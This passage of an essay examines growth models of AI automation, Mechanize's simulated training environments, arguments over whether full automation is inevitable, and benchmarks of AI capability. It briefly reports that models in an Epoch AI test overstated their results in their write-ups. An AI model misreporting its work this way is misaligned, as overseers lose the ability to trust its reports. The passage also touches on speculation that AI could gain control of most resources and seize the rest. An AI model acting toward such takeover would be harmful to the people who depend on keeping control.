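The first objection is strong. In the model with a few tasks left over, almost all income goes to the people who do those tasks as automation nears completion, so the reward for automating them would be enormous. Jones makes the related point that weak links earn high returns. But he also gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a driverless race in 2005, though the potential profits were obvious throughout. Large rewards make it more likely that someone will automate the last tasks, but don't guarantee that it will happen quickly.

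The objection about digital workers seems weaker. Having more of them helps with a bottleneck task only if they can do it, and in that case AI has already automated the task. The last objection could matter a great deal if automation is incomplete, because long-run growth then equals the rate at which people improve. If better tools raised that rate from 0.5% to 2%, the economy in the "slow" ending would grow about as fast as today's.

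Jones and Tonetti do not appear to have replied to Coey directly. The faster version in their March paper partly addresses the third criticism, because in it AI can break with the historical pattern, but the paper still has a single stock of ideas.

### How partial automation could set off an explosion

Davidson has also worked with three economists on a newer model that does separate different kinds of ideas. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in one field can make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. They call growth "explosive" when its rate keeps rising.

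Hardware research is the simplest case. Suppose machines do a share f of it. If chips become twice as good, the machines contribute twice as much and total research effort rises by a factor of 2^f. But each advance makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes 2^β times as much effort. Growth keeps accelerating if f is larger than β. The estimate of β for hardware is about 0.2, so automating more than about 20% of hardware research would be enough.

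When several fields improve the same research machines, their contributions add up, and the condition becomes

f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ + … > 1

For software, β is about 1. If AI automates the same share of software and hardware research, the sum is f/1 + f/0.2, or 6f, and the threshold falls to 17%. Automating general research and the production of goods as well lowers it to 13%. Most of this further drop comes from extra output, which pays for more machines. General research contributes little because its β is about 3.1.

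The condition also helps explain why growth becomes infinite within six years in the paper's simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Fully automating software research brings the sum to about 1, the threshold, and automating 5% of hardware research adds another 0.25. The result therefore depends heavily on the low β for hardware. That value reflects decades in which chips improved very fast, and physical limits could make future advances harder. If β were 0.5, the threshold for hardware research alone would be 50%.

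All three thresholds are based on a σ of 1, at which more machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work. With σ at 0.3, unlimited machines on 20% of research tasks would raise research effort by at most 38%, even if every researcher moved to the other 80%. A one-off gain of that size can't keep growth accelerating. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough.

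Under the task formula, research effort grows at about x/(1−σ) a year once machine work is plentiful, where x is again the share of remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year. If x stays at 10%, research effort grows by about 14% a year at σ = 0.3 and 20% at σ = 0.5. This growth is very fast but steady. It keeps accelerating only if AI takes over a rising share of the remaining tasks each year or automates all of them.

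### Where the two papers part

The models behind the explosion at 13% and the slow path to 2075 thus have much in common. If σ is 1, the last tasks hardly matter, but if it is well below 1, growth depends heavily on how quickly they disappear. The evidence supports a value below 1 for the economy as a whole. There is much less evidence for research, because studies of firms' machines and workers can't show how well extra simulations make up for a missing experiment.

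The papers also assume very different speeds of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's faster version, the share of tasks left to people falls by 4% a year, and would take about 17 years to halve if that rate stayed constant. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress and start it with all software research already automated. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Economists might still disagree if AI progressed faster. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

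Karnofsky's reply that automating a small set of activities might be enough depends most on how a model treats AI research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research draws on general output, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows chip design as much as it slows everything else. That assumption rules out his feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues let software and hardware research advance faster than the rest of the economy, which is closer to what he had in mind.

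Jones and Tonetti's data allow a rough check on that loop because they cover the industry that makes computers and electronics. ChatGPT estimated that machines did more than 85% of that industry's tasks, the highest share of any industry in the study, and were taking over about 4.2% of the rest each year. At that rate, the remaining 15% would take more than 60 years to shrink to 1%. For the loop to work, AI would therefore have to automate chip-making several times faster than earlier machines did, even if nothing in the rest of the economy held it back.

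## Mechanize's plan and how much work AI can do now

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, all from Epoch AI, launched Mechanize, a company meant to bring about the full automation that growth models describe. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, and he and Erdil had helped build GATE. In its launch statement, Mechanize bet that most of the value of AI would come from automating ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Karnofsky's argument about automated science depends more on the latter.

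The founders measured their market by wages. Workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, according to the company's website, quoted in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). Employers would probably pay much less for AI, because competition between suppliers would push the price of the work towards the cost of running the machines. Customers would then get much of the $60 trillion as lower prices. A lot of the work is physical, and Besiroglu said that the company would focus first on white-collar jobs, which don't need robots. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) explains that the company started with software because code can be graded.

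### Training AI on simulated work

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, and sells them to AI labs rather than training models itself. In software, each environment consists of an instruction, a working codebase and a grader. The instruction might be to add a feature to an app or to find a bug. A model makes many attempts, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the best attempts.

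The model can learn without being shown every step, but only if it sometimes succeeds. If all its attempts fail, they get the same score, and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) therefore expect developers to train models first on data from professionals doing the job, and then on simulated work.

The method suits tasks with checkable results because the grader has to score a huge number of attempts automatically. Running tests on code is easy, but it is much harder to check automatically whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the model understood a customer who had only a vague idea of what they wanted. Erdil and his co-founders admit that unless they can grade this part of the work, they can't know whether an AI could be an independent engineer or would only save human engineers time.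 They think software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and one of the last that it automates fully. The journalist Kevin Roose doubts that the approach will work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'* quotes and endorses his remark.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) propose replication training, a way to produce checkable tasks in bulk. The model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. They estimate that an AI lab would need tasks amounting to about 10,000 years of human work to use as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on a model's initial training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had trained on about 600,000 mathematics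 problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each.

In May 2026, Mechanize released a test with a similar task. An AI agent has 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, according to the Chinese news report *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (智东西, 2026).

The founders doubt that replication training will be enough to automate all labour. A model that could build complex software from a precise specification might still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. These tasks require someone to decide what the result should be, and they could easily be among the last few per cent to be automated.

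The founders did not expect full automation soon, either. At the launch in April 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil gave an interview to Patel, a podcaster who had also invested in the company. Its first chapter is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". In the interview, they predicted that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2040 to 2045. AI has become much better at long tasks since they made that forecast.

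In 2026, Google hired away much of Mechanize. Dina reported in August that Google was in talks to hire some of the 35 staff and license the technology in a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Earlier in the year, Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Google had completed the deal by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on one from Business Insider. Besiroglu and more than ten engineers moved to Google DeepMind, and Mechanize is expected to continue with Guive Assadi as chief executive. Google's recent models had been weak at coding, so the deal is good evidence that a leading lab values Mechanize's expertise in software, but much weaker evidence that the method would work for other jobs.

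### Whether people can choose another direction

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that someone will inevitably build AI that fully substitutes for workers. If so, the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

Their first premise is that inventions follow quickly once the things they depend on exist. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The founders estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it two years later. Separate civilizations also tend to arrive at similar technologies, such as irrigation and writing.

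The second premise is that societies can give up a technology only if they have a good substitute or if its advantages are slow to arrive. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Many built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them, because nothing else was nearly as powerful. The founders say societies could give up human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage.

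They then argue that full substitutes for workers would bring a large advantage quickly. A better vacuum helps a cleaner work faster, but each room still needs a person. With fully autonomous robots, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. This is the bottleneck argument from a business's point of view, and it explains why companies would want to automate the last human task. But we can't tell from a strong incentive whether the task is technically easy or when someone will manage it.

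Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI to assist people, calls this view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. In *Technocalvinism*, he accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones but thinks people can choose which to develop first. The peoples of ancient Mexico, for example, put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed the carts.

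His example of renewable energy is more convincing. Governments and investors supported it for years while it was more expensive than fossil fuels, and it eventually became competitive. Drago hopes AI that assists workers could follow the same path. People whose jobs are at risk would pay for tools that kept them competitive, and with so many customers, developers could improve those tools quickly. He also notes that Mechanize was trying to recruit scarce engineers, which it would hardly need to do if their decisions made no difference.

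Drago admits that he can't guarantee success. The comparison with energy is imperfect because solar panels had to become as cheap as coal, whereas a person with an AI assistant would have to do better than the AI alone. Under full automation, adding a person would raise the cost without improving the result, except where customers want a human. Drago therefore makes a good case that people can influence the order and speed of development, but a weaker one that they can permanently avoid full automation.

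Even if full automation is inevitable, how quickly it arrives matters a great deal for wages, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Barnett and his co-founders concede that regulation may delay a technology, so their argument for hastening automation depends on whether having it sooner would be good.

### Objections to hastening it

Critics immediately objected to Mechanize on safety grounds. Dyos reports that Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu that Mechanize was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Others suspected that Epoch AI's research, which many readers had valued as independent analysis, had been helping companies build more powerful systems.

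In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil said that AI would probably gain control of most resources gradually, as part of the economy, and would then have little reason to seize the rest by force. The blogger thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, asks why it wouldn't take the rest anyway, since people couldn't stop it. The founders also said they were unsure whether faster progress made a good outcome more or less likely, and that people alive now would die because of delay. If they are right to be unsure about the risk, their case for speed depends mainly on the benefits arriving sooner, and on giving less weight to future generations.

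The other main objection concerns who would get the wealth. At the launch, Besiroglu said wages would rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI could not perform. That may be true for a while under partial automation, but full automation would leave no such roles. Barnett had been more pessimistic earlier in 2025. In a passage Drago quotes, he guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

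The founders later answered that most people could do well without wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while income from investments, property and government transfers rises. They compare humanity's future with that of Qatar's citizens, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive generous benefits while migrants do most of the work. They calculate that if output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They think governments would share the wealth because rich countries already do. Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to 15–35% now.

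Drago replies that many other oil-rich states have treated their people badly. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to invest in them, and automated policing could make it harder for them to demand a share. This seems a serious problem for the founders' argument, because welfare spending grew while governments depended on taxes from people's work. The founders also call the risk of destitution small only for citizens of high-income democracies, which leaves out most of the world's population.

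### What AI can do at a computer

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) is one of the more direct measures of progress towards full automation of computer work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

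This is a large improvement in 13 months, but the best model still falls short on more than half of the projects. An agent gets no credit for doing most of a project well if the finished work is worse than the professional's, even though a person who fixed the remaining faults might still save a lot of time. AI could therefore do well over 41.3% of the tasks in these projects while scoring 41.3% on whole projects. But the score may overstate how much AI can do in many office jobs, which are harder to separate from meetings, colleagues and changing priorities than a self-contained freelance project is.

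The evaluator METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

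At that rate, the horizon would pass 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in roughly nine months. Software work would still not be fully automated, because someone has to notice the failures of a model that fails half the time. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the rate of improvement is harder to determine.

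Inventing something new seems to have been harder for AI than carrying out a well-specified task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results don't measure their ability to invent it.

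One invention is a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the result is some evidence that AI research was not close to full automation in autumn 2026, even though AI was doing much of the coding. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would require this gap to close very quickly.

An earlier experiment shows how the human part of a job can change as AI improves. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member gave AI agents three pieces of his own work in early 2026. One agent rebuilt the website for GATE, but with wrong predictions and missing features. Another wrote an article, but even after giving it about forty comments, he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. A third copied an article onto a publishing site but made up the footnotes. Newer models would probably do better, and he expected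 AI to manage all three tasks by about 2029. But he did not expect to lose his job then. For instance, if AI became better than the staff at preparing questions for a podcast, they would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people can keep moving to new tasks for surprisingly long, although not forever.

### What businesses use, and what robots still have to do

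Deployment is well behind these capabilities. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. These figures count firms, not tasks, so a company that only drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as one that has automated its whole customer service department. AI must do much less than a quarter of the work in many of these firms.

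The low figure is compatible with rapid progress in AI capability, because firms need time to reorganize and many have work that AI still can't do. But it means that some tasks AI can already do are not cheap and plentiful in practice. Growth models that treat a task as automated once AI can do it will predict faster growth than an economy with such delays can achieve.

None of the three capability measures includes physical work, and experts disagree widely about how soon machines could do it. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI systems could keep themselves running and increase their numbers if every human died. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about humanoid robots and about tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but can't easily write down. Karnofsky's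 loop of computers, mines and factories could start before AI met this standard, because people could help at first.

### Proofs that took a day to check and a drug that will take years

Karnofsky also worried that automated researchers would have to wait for experiments. Mathematics shows how fast research can go without that wait. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

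A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and there was a Lean version the next day. Neither this proof nor the Riemann proof needed a laboratory, a volunteer or a permit. But the Riemann proof was not fully automated, because Alpöge guided the approach, although he says Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

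Drug development is very different. Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. On 9 September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. A more intelligent model could not shorten that time much by finding compounds faster, because the compound already exists. Doctors have to recruit patients and follow them long enough to see whether the drug helps, and regulators then have to review the results.

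So Karnofsky's worry is well founded for any one drug, but trials may not limit the total pace of medical progress as severely. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, companies could test many of them at once, and more would reach patients each year even if every trial took as long as before. This would require far more patients, doctors and money. AI could also help by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since a failed trial takes as long as a successful one.

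Research on AI falls somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers and need no patients, but still take time and expensive chips. In Epoch AI's test, more experiments might have helped, but the models had already run thousands of dollars' worth and recovered only a small part of the human method's gain. The models were probably limited more by the quality of their ideas than by the wait for results.
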